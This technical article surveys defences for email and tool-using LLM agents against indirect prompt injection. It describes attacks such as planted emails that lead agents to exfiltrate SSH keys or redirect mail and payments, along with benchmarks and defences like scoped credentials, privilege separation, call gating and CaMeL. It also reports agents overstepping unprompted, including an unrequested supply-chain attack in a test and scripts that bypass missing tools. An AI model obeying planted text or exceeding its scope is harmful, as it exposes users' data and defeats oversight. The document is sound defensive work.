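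They then added a short prefix to the planted text, only to make it match a particular question. They found the prefix by repeatedly querying the embedding model through its public interface, without seeing the model's inner workings or the other documents in the collection. As few as ten tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough. The prefix raised retrieval to nearly 100% across the 11 collections and eight embedding models, and the attack cost as little as $0.21 per target question for OpenAI's models.

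The attacker does have to choose what kind of question to target, because a prefix that matches questions about travel expenses won't necessarily help when the user asks about a contract. Chang and colleagues argue that general questions on common subjects are a realistic target. In one of their examples, the user asks for a summary of how the company handles deal checkout and broker confirmation, and the mailbox already holds many genuine emails on the subject.

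In one test by Chang and colleagues, a user asked a system of several cooperating agents to summarise emails on a frequently discussed topic. The system retrieved a single planted email, and GPT-4o then ran a Python script that sent out the user's SSH keys, the secret files that let a person log in to other computers. Chang and colleagues report a success rate of "over 80%" in their abstract but "up to 80%" in their introduction, so roughly 80% is a safer figure. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and the rate for a current model could be very different.

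This test shows that the route claimed in CVE-2025-46059, from an email to running code, can exist in practice when the agents can run scripts.

The LLMail-Inject challenge combined both factors with a third, the attacker's ability to learn. Participants wrote emails that tried to make a simulated assistant send a message without authorisation, and the organisers varied the model, the defences and the way the assistant retrieved mail. Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) published 208,095 different submissions from 839 people, an average of about 248 each, so participants had many chances to see what failed and try something else. Testers can reuse these submissions, but replayed emails don't adapt when they fail.

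### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Developers often begin with a fixed set of attacks so that they can compare results across versions of an agent. InjecAgent (Zhan et al., 2024), an early and influential example, contained 1,054 test cases in which a simulated tool returned planted instructions. An agent built on GPT-4 followed them 24% of the time, and adding more forceful wording nearly doubled that rate. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the 24% is mainly of historical interest.

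Fixed sets of attack texts go out of date because model developers can train on them and filters can learn to recognise them. A falling success rate may then mean only that the model has learned those texts. In the main experiment by Wu and colleagues, a tester with only the old templates would have reported a success rate of at most 8%, and the four frameworks and six models would have looked fairly safe. Text written for email succeeded at least nine times as often.

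Averaging the results over every attack text in a test set also understates the risk, because an attacker would use only the text that works best.

In a better test, therefore, a person or another model attacks the finished agent with its defences on and gets feedback after each attempt. The tester should report the number of attempts as well as the final rate. If a tester runs 50 texts five times each, the best text's score may be partly luck, so the tester should run that text again, perhaps 100 times, and report only the new result.

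The same questions apply to the injection results that OpenAI and Anthropic publish in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. A rate for one attempt isn't comparable with a rate for an attacker who gets 100 attempts. The vendor may also have tested the model with filters that developers won't have when they call it directly, or with tools quite unlike their own. These figures help developers choose between one vendor's models if the test stayed the same, but they can't replace a test of the finished agent.

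### Overreach with nobody attacking

The agent may do things nobody requested even in the clean runs. In the earlier example, it sent two unrequested messages in 200 runs without any planted text. A tester who subtracts those two as background noise will get a better estimate of the attack rate, but will also discard evidence that the agent can send a user's mail without a request or an attack.

To count these cases, the tester has to list each task's permitted effects before running it. A request to summarise the weekend's mail permits none, but two people could reasonably disagree about which replies "Deal with anything urgent" covers. It helps to have two people judge the same logs independently and to report how often they disagree, because an overstepping rate of 2% means little if the judges differ on 10% of the runs.

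An agent has little reason to overstep when its permitted tools are enough to finish the job, so a test should include some tasks that are impossible within the agent's limits. The tester might remove access to a file the agent needs, make a tool return an error, or ask for a payment above the agent's spending limit. The agent should then stop and tell the user. OpenAI's example of the agent that tried to renew a software subscription has this structure.

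Some mistakes are visible before they have any effect. HALLPERM, a test of how agents treat their permissions, measures how often an agent submits parameters that a tool's documentation doesn't list and how often it falsely claims to have a privilege. An agent might add an invented "administrator" setting to a search call, for example. The tool may simply ignore the setting, but a loosely written tool might accept it, so the tester should record the call even when nothing happens.

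A false claim of privilege exists only in the agent's words, so it needs to be counted separately from the effects of the agent's actions. It can still cause harm indirectly. For example, a user who reads that the agent has permission to delete old records may approve a deletion they would otherwise have questioned.

Measuring unprompted overreach also requires larger samples than its low rate might suggest. Accidents increase with ordinary use, while the number of attacks depends on how many people attempt them. An agent that oversteps in 0.1% of tasks and handles 1,000 tasks a day will overstep about once a day. A test of 300 runs without an attacker would miss that fault about three times in four.

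Agents can overreach seriously even without an attacker. The Next Web reports a September 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In a simulated environment, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Nobody had requested the attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the task.

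AISI ran the test with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to catch dangerous hacking activity, switched off. The figures therefore don't estimate how often a customer's agent would do the same. The whole attack also took place in simulation, and a cyber exercise gives a model far more reason to attack something than a request to summarise mail does.

The two models' rates count only completed attacks, which require skill as well as a willingness to leave the assigned scope. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate could be lower because it tried less often, failed more often, or both. A tester can separate these causes by placing a decoy just outside the agent's assigned scope and recording every attempt to reach it, including failed ones.

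## Removing tools, narrowing credentials and isolating code

Even if attacks rarely succeed, every email gives an attacker another chance, and the success rate can change with the next model. Developers can also make some effects impossible, whatever the model decides. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can reliably meet this requirement with current models, so developers have to give up some functionality.

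A hypothetical mail assistant summarises messages, totals invoices and sends replies that the user dictates. Its developer has given it the five GmailToolkit tools, a code runner, a web fetcher and full access to the mailbox. It has four read channels and four effects, which makes 16 pairs. The table shows the number of pairs as the developer applies each limit, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

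| Step | Effects that still work | Pairs | Function lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Draft, send, run code, web request | 4 × 4 = 16 | |
| Remove the web fetcher and the draft tool | Send, run code | 3 × 2 = 6 | Online look-ups, saved drafts |
| Replace full access with read-only plus send | Send, run code | 3 × 2 = 6 | None, because no tool deletes mail |
| Move sending to a separate process | Run code | 3 × 1 = 3 | Replies that use text from the mailbox |
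| Replace the code runner with fixed fields | None | 0 | Calculations the developer didn't plan for |

### Dropping tools

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has access to every tool, whether or not the current task needs it. Models don't reliably choose the weakest tool that will do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. A developer can instruct the model to prefer weaker tools, but it may not follow the instruction, so removing the tools a task doesn't need is a more reliable way to keep the model from calling them.

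Toolkits encourage developers to load more tools than they need. LangChain's thank-you-note example loads five Gmail tools but needs only the one that creates drafts. An agent with just that tool would have no read channel and therefore no pairs. LangChain documents each tool separately, and a developer can load one without the rest.

Counting pairs can overstate the benefit of removing a tool. Dropping one of the three reading tools would cut the number of pairs from six to four, but the other two would still bring in the same strangers' text. Removing the last tool that can send, or the last that can run code, helps much more.

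Developers also need to check which tools the model actually receives. Microsoft (2026) found that its agent framework, Semantic Kernel, offered the model a helper function that had been labelled as a tool by mistake. The function copied files from an isolated cloud container, where the framework could run code, to the host, the machine running the agent. Planted text could therefore lead the model to save a program in a folder where Windows would run it at the next sign-in. Microsoft removed the label in version 1.71.0 of the .NET edition. Developers can still call the function from their own code, so the change removed almost no functionality.

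A stricter version changes the tools as the task proceeds. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends having the model plan the task first, then giving it only the tool for the current step. An agent that is reading mail would have no send tool. An attacker can still use planted text to misuse the tools in the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that can only find and move files. An attacker could still have it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

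### What each Gmail credential allows

Removing a tool doesn't narrow the access token, which a script could still use. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope possible. Its main Gmail scopes differ as follows.

| Scope | Read mail | Write drafts | Send | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | Headers and labels only | No | No | No |
| `gmail.readonly` | Yes, and settings | No | No | No |
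| `gmail.send` | No | No | Yes | No |
| `gmail.compose` | Drafts only | Yes | Yes | Drafts only |
| `gmail.modify` | Yes | Yes | Yes | To the trash |
| Full access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permanently |

Gmail has no scope that allows writing drafts but not sending them. A developer who wants a person to send every message can leave out the send tool, but a script with the `gmail.compose` token could still send mail. The developer therefore also has to keep the token out of reach of any code the model writes.

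Google says an application should request full access to a user's mail only if it has to delete messages immediately and permanently. Google's *Restricted Scopes* adds that full access covers IMAP, SMTP and POP3, the older protocols that ordinary mail programs use. Someone who stole a full-access token could therefore use it with standard mail software.

The `gmail.modify` scope is narrower than GmailToolkit's default but still allows moving mail to the trash. According to Google's descriptions, `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose` together cover the five tools without allowing this. The assistant in the example has no draft tool, so it needs only `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`. Limiting it to those two scopes removes no pairs from the table, but a stolen token could no longer delete anything.

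Sometimes no single credential is the narrowest. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, counts one grant as smaller than another only if the second permits everything the first permits. By that definition, up to seven of Gmail's 14 scopes are mutually incomparable. For example, `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send` are incomparable because each allows something the other doesn't.

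This is only a problem when two grants are each sufficient for the same task, neither includes the other, and neither can be cut down. Xu found this for 3.2% of tasks built from Google's published tables and about 30% of those built from Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services. For reading the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, one minimal grant covers 286 operations and includes write access. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations across more services. A developer worried about damage would choose the read-only grant, while one worried about leaks might choose the grant that covers fewer operations.

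The percentages describe the vendors' tables, not the tasks that real agents perform, but they are still a reason not to let the agent choose its own credential. When Xu offered six frontier models a mix of minimal and larger grants, the models picked a minimal one 99% of the time. In 22.1% of all decisions, though, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

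### The advice to use read-only credentials

A read-only credential is the right choice for an assistant that only summarises mail, but it protects the mailbox from changes much better than it protects the messages from disclosure.

As in the earlier pair count, the pairs that end in a code runner or a web fetcher remain. The code runner is more dangerous if its scripts can reach both the token and the network, because one script could then download the whole mailbox and send it elsewhere without another call to a Gmail tool.

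Read access can be enough to do serious damage, as in Zenity's attack, where the agent watched a mailbox for verification codes. Google's classification reflects this by putting `gmail.readonly` in its most tightly controlled class, along with full access, and `gmail.send` one class lower.

The `gmail.metadata` scope is narrower because it hides message bodies. An assistant with this scope can count or sort mail but not summarise it. Strangers can still get text to the assistant, because the scope exposes headers, including subject lines, and the Gemini attack needed only a calendar title.

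Better advice would be to use a read-only credential and then remove or isolate every other effect the agent has.

### Reading in one process and acting in another

An assistant that has to send mail needs more than a read-only credential, so its developer can divide the work between two processes. One reads mail with the `gmail.readonly` token and has no tools that take actions. The other sends mail with the `gmail.send` token, which can't open any mail, and receives the user's dictated words directly. The processes must not share files or memory that would give one access to the other's token.

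The protection then depends on what the reader may pass to the sender, since free text could carry planted instructions. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) allow only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. They also cap the length of any list the reader passes, because a long series of numbers could spell out a sentence.

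Three agents use this design. In a shopping agent, the reader turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is, and the acting model receives the medians. In a calendar agent, the reader turns an email thread into a list of proposed time slots. In a bug-fixing agent, it turns a bug report into a category, file numbers and line numbers.

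| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

The split caused no measurable loss when the information the agent needed fit into a few numbers or time slots. The bug fixer produced about a third fewer successful fixes, because bug reports often contain explanations that line numbers can't convey. A stronger model might lose less.

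The measured zeros are weak evidence on their own, since the researchers used one fixed attack text per agent. The better argument is that a number from 0 to 10 can't contain an instruction. But this only protects against instructions in text that goes through the reader. The shopping agent's acting model still reads the rest of the product page directly, so a seller could plant instructions in the product description.

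An attacker can also supply false values, which Jacob and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent. A developer should therefore assume that a stranger chooses every value the reader returns. If the reader can only choose a meeting time from a fixed list, the worst result is an inconvenient meeting. But the rules also allow a field called "approve payment" with the values yes and no, which would let a stranger approve a payment.

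Some tasks require free text. In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the acting model handles such text only through a variable whose contents it can't read. For example, if the user wants today's schedule sent to a manager, the acting model writes a send call with the manager's address and a label in place of the schedule. Ordinary software replaces the label with the schedule just before sending.

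In this design, a planted calendar entry can't add a recipient or call another tool, but it can change what the manager receives. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) demonstrates this limit with a formal model in which the reader quotes private notes in a reply and the plan then sends that reply. The reader should therefore have access only to messages that the recipient may see. A less careful agent might also read sealed text later, for example after Jacob and colleagues' calendar agent copies a sealed meeting description into the user's calendar.

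GitHub uses a similar split in Agentic Workflows, a product that runs coding agents automatically on a project. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent can read the repository but can only request changes, such as opening an issue. After the agent exits, ordinary software filters the requests and removes secrets from their text. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* says a separate job with write permission then carries out the permitted requests, up to a limit for each type of change.

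GitHub says this design adds one job to each workflow. The agent gets only a receipt for each request, so it can't react if a change fails. The requests contain free text, so planted instructions can still end up in an issue that another agent reads.

### Parsing the model's output instead of running it

Removing the code runner doesn't help if the application runs what the model writes. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other user and validate its output before passing it on. Application code should never pass model output to a shell or to a function that runs text as code.

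The invoice application from earlier could have the model return a list of amounts and one operation, chosen from "sum", "average" and "largest". The application would reject any reply with extra fields, check that each amount is a number in a plausible range, and then call a function that the developer wrote. A planted invoice could still make the total wrong, but it couldn't add code for the application to run. The application also couldn't answer questions that need another operation until the developer added it.

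Putting the output into fields isn't enough if the application later runs a field as code. Microsoft's researchers used Semantic Kernel to build a hotel finder with a search tool that took a city name. The name was ordinary text in the correct field, but the framework inserted it into a line of Python and evaluated the result. Planted text could therefore run a program on the host, even though the only tool listed was a hotel search.

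The framework first checked the line against a list of forbidden names, but the researchers got around the check by using names that weren't listed. The check in PALChain had the same weakness. Python has so many ways to perform the same operation that such a list is likely to miss some. Microsoft's fix, in version 1.39.4 of the Python package, mainly lists what is allowed, such as comparisons and simple arithmetic, and rejects the rest. An even simpler design would compare each hotel's stored city with the requested one, without generating any code.

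AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* warns that developers often validate what users enter but not the values the model supplies. Each value needs a check that suits its use. For a file path, the application should find the real location and confirm that it is in a permitted folder. For a database, it should send the model's values separately from the query. If the model writes the whole query, the application can't separate them, so the developer needs a database account that can read only the necessary tables.

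The zero in the table also depends on the chat window showing answers as plain text and loading no images. This means users lose embedded pictures and may have to copy links by hand.

### What a sandbox has to withhold

Some agents, especially those for coding and data analysis, have to run code that nobody anticipated. Their developers can run it in a sandbox, but the protection depends on what the code can reach from inside.

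Network access is the first thing to withhold. GitHub puts each agent in a container and routes its traffic through a firewall that permits only listed destinations. The restriction also has to cover other services on the same machine. Microsoft (2026) found during development that a web page visited by an agent in its AutoGen Studio could reach a privileged local service and run code on the host. The affected part never appeared in a packaged release. An agent can also leak data through a permitted destination that accepts uploads, and GitHub warns that an agent could hide secrets in a public issue.

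Secrets are often in places that any program on the machine can read, such as environment variables, configuration files and logs. GitHub keeps the key for the language model in a separate proxy and the tool credentials in a separate gateway. The agent sends its requests through them and never receives the key or credentials. This prevents theft, but a hijacked agent can still make any request that the gateway accepts.

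Withholding the host's files is harder, because coding agents need compilers and other installed software. GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the host's file system and covers selected folders with empty ones, but code in the sandbox can still read any files that the developer forgot to cover. Functions that move files into or out of the sandbox need checks too. Semantic Kernel's upload function accepted any path on the host, so planted text could make the agent copy login keys into the sandbox.

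If an agent serves several people, each person's code should run in a new sandbox that contains only that person's data. Otherwise, a script planted through one user's mail could read files left by another. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly recommend blocking an agent's access to other users' data for the whole session. Starting a new sandbox takes time, and users lose any files and settings they don't save elsewhere.

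Code in a sandbox with all these limits can still do harm. It can damage the files it was given, produce a false total or use up memory and processor time, although time and memory limits reduce the last problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that data can also leave through the results, for instance in a chart. If the agent then sends the chart to someone, that person receives the data despite the sandbox.

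Code the agent writes may also leave the sandbox. A planted instruction could make a coding agent add a hidden flaw to a patch. The flaw does nothing in the sandbox but takes effect once someone merges the patch and runs the code. A sandbox therefore removes the pairs that end in code only if whatever receives the results treats them as untrusted data.

### When a limit is too narrow or does nothing

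A limit that is too narrow usually causes refusals during ordinary work. For example, Gmail rejects a call because the token lacks a permission, or the agent abandons a task halfway. GitHub's agents can report a missing tool, so the developer can see what the task needed. AWS recommends alarms for sudden rises in authorisation and validation failures, but an attack could also cause such a rise. The limit is probably too narrow if the refused action was part of what the user asked for.

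Other signs don't appear in the logs. Users may start pasting their mail into an assistant with no limits, or a developer may restore full access to stop the complaints. An agent without a send tool might also try to send mail with a script. GitHub says that agents have a "surprisingly deep toolbox of tricks" for completing their tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging a limit by its false refusals, its burden on users and the delay it adds, as well as the attacks it prevents.

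An ineffective limit is harder to notice because everything keeps working. The developer can test for one without the model by using the agent's token to try to send a message, which Gmail should refuse. A short script inside the sandbox can try to open a web page, contact a local service and read a decoy secret on the host. If any of these attempts succeeds, the limit isn't working. A common cause is an old token that keeps its original permissions after the developer narrows the scope in the code. The developer has to revoke that token and have the user sign in again.

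## Checking each tool call before it runs

Some assistants have to read strangers' mail and also send mail based on it, so their developers can't remove this last dangerous combination. They can still put a check between the model's tool call and the software that runs it. The check has to finish before the call runs, whereas the warning in Manus came afterwards.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a summary of today's mail to their manager. In one of the emails, a stranger asks for the summary to go to a different address. The model could obey by sending a second copy there, or by sending the only copy there instead of to the manager. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPI*, a toolkit for testing defences, call the first "action injection" and the second "action deflection". Deflection is harder to spot because the log shows a single send, as expected. The stranger could instead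 try to change what the summary says.

| Check | Second copy to the stranger | Manager's address swapped | Summary distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on recipients | Stopped, unless the rule permits the address | Stopped, unless the rule permits the address | Missed |
| Plan fixed before reading | Stopped | Stopped if the user typed the address, otherwise up to the model | Missed |
| Tracking where values came from | Stopped | Stopped if the address comes from a trusted contact list | Missed |
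| Cleaning tool results | Usually stopped | Often missed | Often missed |
| Human approval | Depends on what the user sees and reads | Depends on what the user sees and reads | Caught only by comparing the summary with the mail |

### How AgentDojo scores a defence

Most published results for these checks come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated environments (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank). The original version pairs each of 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same environment, for a total of 629 combinations. A later version has more attacker goals and 949 combinations.

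After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and the agent's answer to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because planted text that misleads the agent might also mislead the judge. They also report benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack.

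The environment comes with a few standard attack texts. Many researchers test only against those, although Debenedetti and colleagues warned from the start against relying on a fixed set.

### Permission for the tool and permission for the call

The decision to give an agent a tool for sending email is separate from the decision to let it send a particular summary to a particular address. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls the first decision capability gating and the second per-call authorisation. Software that checks only the format of a call can't make the second decision, because a stranger's address has the same valid format as the manager's.

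In the paper's threat model, the attacker can write content that the agent reads but can't change the agent's code, its tools or the rules that govern them. Mellafe Zuvic assumes that this content will sometimes manipulate the model and asks what the software does with the tool call the model then writes.

To find out, he read the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents use the payment company's services. All three limit which tools the model can call. By default, none of them checks the values in a call against a policy and blocks the call if it doesn't comply. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks the format of the inputs, and runs it. Developers can add a human approval step in LangChain or LlamaIndex, but neither requires one. With Stripe's toolkit, a developer can restrict the permitted actions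 and the access key, but within those limits the toolkit passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

Mellafe Zuvic argues that these defaults should be hardened but does not claim that any of them warrants a CVE. His findings are consistent with LangChain's position in the GmailToolkit dispute that the application has to supply the missing protection. They also show that a developer who follows the defaults won't have that protection.

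His own check, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools and uses no language model. It refuses a call if:

- the policy doesn't list the tool
- a restricted input, such as an account or address, isn't on the permitted list
- a payment isn't an ordinary number between zero and a set ceiling
- the tool requires a one-time key to prevent repeated execution, and the key is missing
- anything goes wrong during the check itself

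The operator writes these rules, and they must not include anything the model produces, even indirectly, because text that can change a call could then also change the rule that checks it.

For the mail summary, the developer could make the manager's address the only permitted recipient. ScopeGate would then refuse both the second copy and the swapped address. This would not help if the attacker had taken over a permitted address. The user also couldn't send the summary to anyone else until someone edited the list of permitted recipients. ScopeGate checks only the calls that pass through it, so a script with access to the mail token could bypass it. Narrow credentials are therefore still necessary.

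In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain's default code ran a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker, while ScopeGate blocked the same call. ScopeGate also blocked 48 handwritten attempts to bypass it with disguised characters, altered tool names and strange numbers. One of these attempts had exposed a fault in an earlier prototype, which accepted the special value "NaN" ("not a number") as a payment within the limit.

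Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate against an attacker that adapts. The attacker, a language model called GLM-5.2, had 40 rounds to get an unauthorised call past it and was given the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, all of which failed, and the other rounds produced nine malformed calls and two legitimate ones. This is a short test of an easy case, because an attacker learns little from being told that an account isn't on a list. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls. The paper doesn't report how many tasks an agent completes with the check in place, so the check's effect on ordinary work is unknown.

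A related test gives a reason not to leave the decision to the model, particularly a low-cost one. Without a gate, 12 low-cost models attempted the unauthorised call 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models.

### Recipients that nobody listed in advance

A mail assistant usually has to write to people its developer has never heard of, so a short fixed list of recipients won't work. Progent, one of the defences Wu and colleagues tested, has a language model write rules for each request. NOMOS instead turns an organisation's written policy into fixed rules before the agent starts work. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) compared the two on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the open model gemma-4-26B for the agent throughout. All three work at the company that built NOMOS.

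| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent, with rules written by a model | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

With only 16 user tasks, the difference in completed tasks between Progent and NOMOS could be due to chance. Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. A rule based on that request can't specify the right account, so a payment to the attacker's account passes the check. The same problem arises when a user writes "my manager" instead of an address.

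NOMOS permits payments only to accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. The rule stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but it also stopped the legitimate payment in one of the two bill tasks, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent diverted an injected payment to a known payee, which the rule allows. A similar rule for mail would permit messages to anyone the user has written to before, so a planted email could still cause the agent to send the summary to a former supplier.

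Rules like this reduce task completion most when the agent has to act on names it finds by reading. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, a stricter rule cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of tasks the agent completed when no attack was present fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. A developer would probably switch off a check that blocked that much work.

### Fixing the plan before reading

Another approach is to have the model choose its tools before it reads any outside text. In *IPIGUARD* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions and produces a graph of the calls it will need. For the mail summary, the graph might contain four calls: find today's mail, read it, look up the manager's address, and send the summary. Arrows show which calls need another call's result. The model marks any input that isn't available yet, such as the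 text of the summary, as unknown.

The software then runs the calls in order, and the model fills in the unknown inputs as results arrive. The model can add calls that read information but not ones that change anything. The plan contains only one call that sends anything, so the model can't send a second copy to the stranger.

The swapped address is harder to stop. If the user typed the manager's address, it is in the plan before the model reads any mail. If the agent has to look it up, the model fills it in while the stranger's email is in its context and may choose the wrong address. An and colleagues prompt the model to put any instruction it finds into a new, separate call. The software tells the model that this call has finished, without running it, so that the model returns to the user's task. This works only if the model recognises the instruction and puts it in the separate call.

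With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, IPIGuard cut the success rate of the strongest of four attacks from 27.19% to 0.64%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 67.01% of tasks with IPIGuard and 68.04% without it. The average task took 13.9 seconds instead of 7.1 and used more than twice as much input text. The plan alone, without the decoy or extra reading calls, left attack success at 3.18%, so some of the protection depends on the model. An and colleagues used attacks with fixed wording, so their results provide little evidence of how IPIGuard would perform against an attacker who knows about the decoy.

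Letting the agent add reading calls is also riskier than An and colleagues suggest. They attribute some of AgentDojo's recorded attack successes to harmless behaviour, such as visiting a website the attacker chose. But such a visit could carry the summary to the stranger, so a developer who uses IPIGuard should classify a web fetcher as a tool that acts.

A fixed plan also can't handle a request to read a to-do list and do what it says, because the agent doesn't know which actions are needed until it has read the list. An and colleagues advise users not to make such requests, which is sensible, but handling them is a common reason for having an assistant.

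### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the plan and also keeps a record of where each value came from. It builds on the dual LLM pattern. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside text, and writes a short Python program that calls the tools.
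2. A second model, which has no tools, handles tasks that involve outside text, such as summarising an email.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which sources each value depends on.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the inputs and their sources with a security policy, and blocks the call if the policy forbids it.

For the mail summary, the program fetches the mail, has the second model summarise it, takes the manager's address from the contact list and sends the result. The stranger's email can influence the summary, but it can't add a send to the program or put an address in the recipient field. If the user says the manager's address is somewhere in today's mail, the program has to extract it from text that outsiders may have written. The policy is then needed, and the interpreter can block the send because it has a record that the address came from an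 email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what CaMeL's policies stop.

A good policy is difficult to write. A rule that blocks any action whose inputs depend on untrusted data would block every mail summary, since all of them depend on mail from outsiders. A more useful rule would allow such data in the body of the email but not in the recipient field.

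Tracking can also mark too much as untrusted. If a model reads a document and a stranger's email but uses only the document, a cautious system marks the result as dependent on both. *Sightline* (2026) calls this label creep and tries to reduce it by estimating which inputs affected the result. In recorded runs of an agent built on Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the label creep, with an "episode miss rate" of 3.9%. A policy that blocked actions with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 attack calls.

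According to Yu, Kim and Choi, the original CaMeL paper reports no successful attacks for some models on AgentDojo. With CaMeL, agents completed 77% of tasks in the paper's main configuration, compared with 84% without it. The drop in completion rate ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across six configurations.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. They set no security policies, so their results cover only the separation between the plan and outside text.

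| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's low attack success rate without CaMeL may not mean that it resists attacks, since the model completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn against treating GPT-5.5's rate of zero as proof of immunity, because the tests used a fixed set of attack texts.

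The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the way one agent passes instructions to another. Suppose one agent coordinates the work, another summarizes a stranger's email and a third sends messages. The coordinator never shows the summary to its own planning model, but it may paste the summary into an instruction telling the sending agent to email it to the manager. The sending agent treats the whole instruction as a request from its user, so its planning model reads the stranger's text and may add a second email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-5.2 and a database of job applicants. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, passes the instruction and the data separately and blocks any instruction that contains the result of a tool call.

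The protection has substantial drawbacks. On AssetOpsBench, a test in which several agents cooperate on professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. Developers also have to document the format of each tool's results, because the planning model writes its program before any tool has returned a result.

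Blocking calls reduces task completion less when agents have a way to continue after a refusal. *APPA* (2026) also tracks data but offers the agent a remedy when it blocks a call. On the AgentThreatBench benchmark, none of 720 attacks across three models succeeded, and agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks. In the paper's "open" control condition, comparable agents completed at least 90% of tasks, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. On a second benchmark, removing the remedies lowered one agent's completion rate to 35.0%.

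### Cleaning what the tools return

The methods so far limit what can happen after planted text reaches a model. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, try to remove the text before the agent's model sees it. When the agent decides to call a tool, a model specifies what data the tool should return, in what format and within what limits. Once the result arrives, a model extracts only the data that fits. If the agent looks up a manager's email address, for example, it receives the address but not the notes on the contact card, where someone could have planted instructions.

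The agent can't summarise an email from a few extracted fields, so the researchers added a second step for long text. They show the text to a model and check whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, a model removes the part of the text that prompted the call.

On AgentDojo, the two steps together stopped nearly all runs of the strongest of three fixed attacks, but they also prevented a lot of legitimate work.

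| Model | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed without an attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.45%, 0.53% | 61.86%, 48.45% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.23%, 0.00% | 49.48%, 28.87% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.82%, 0.11% | 83.51%, 45.36% |

Qwen3-32B completed the most tasks without the defence and had the largest drop in completed tasks with it. Yu, Cheng and Liu found that the model often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and deleted something the task needed.

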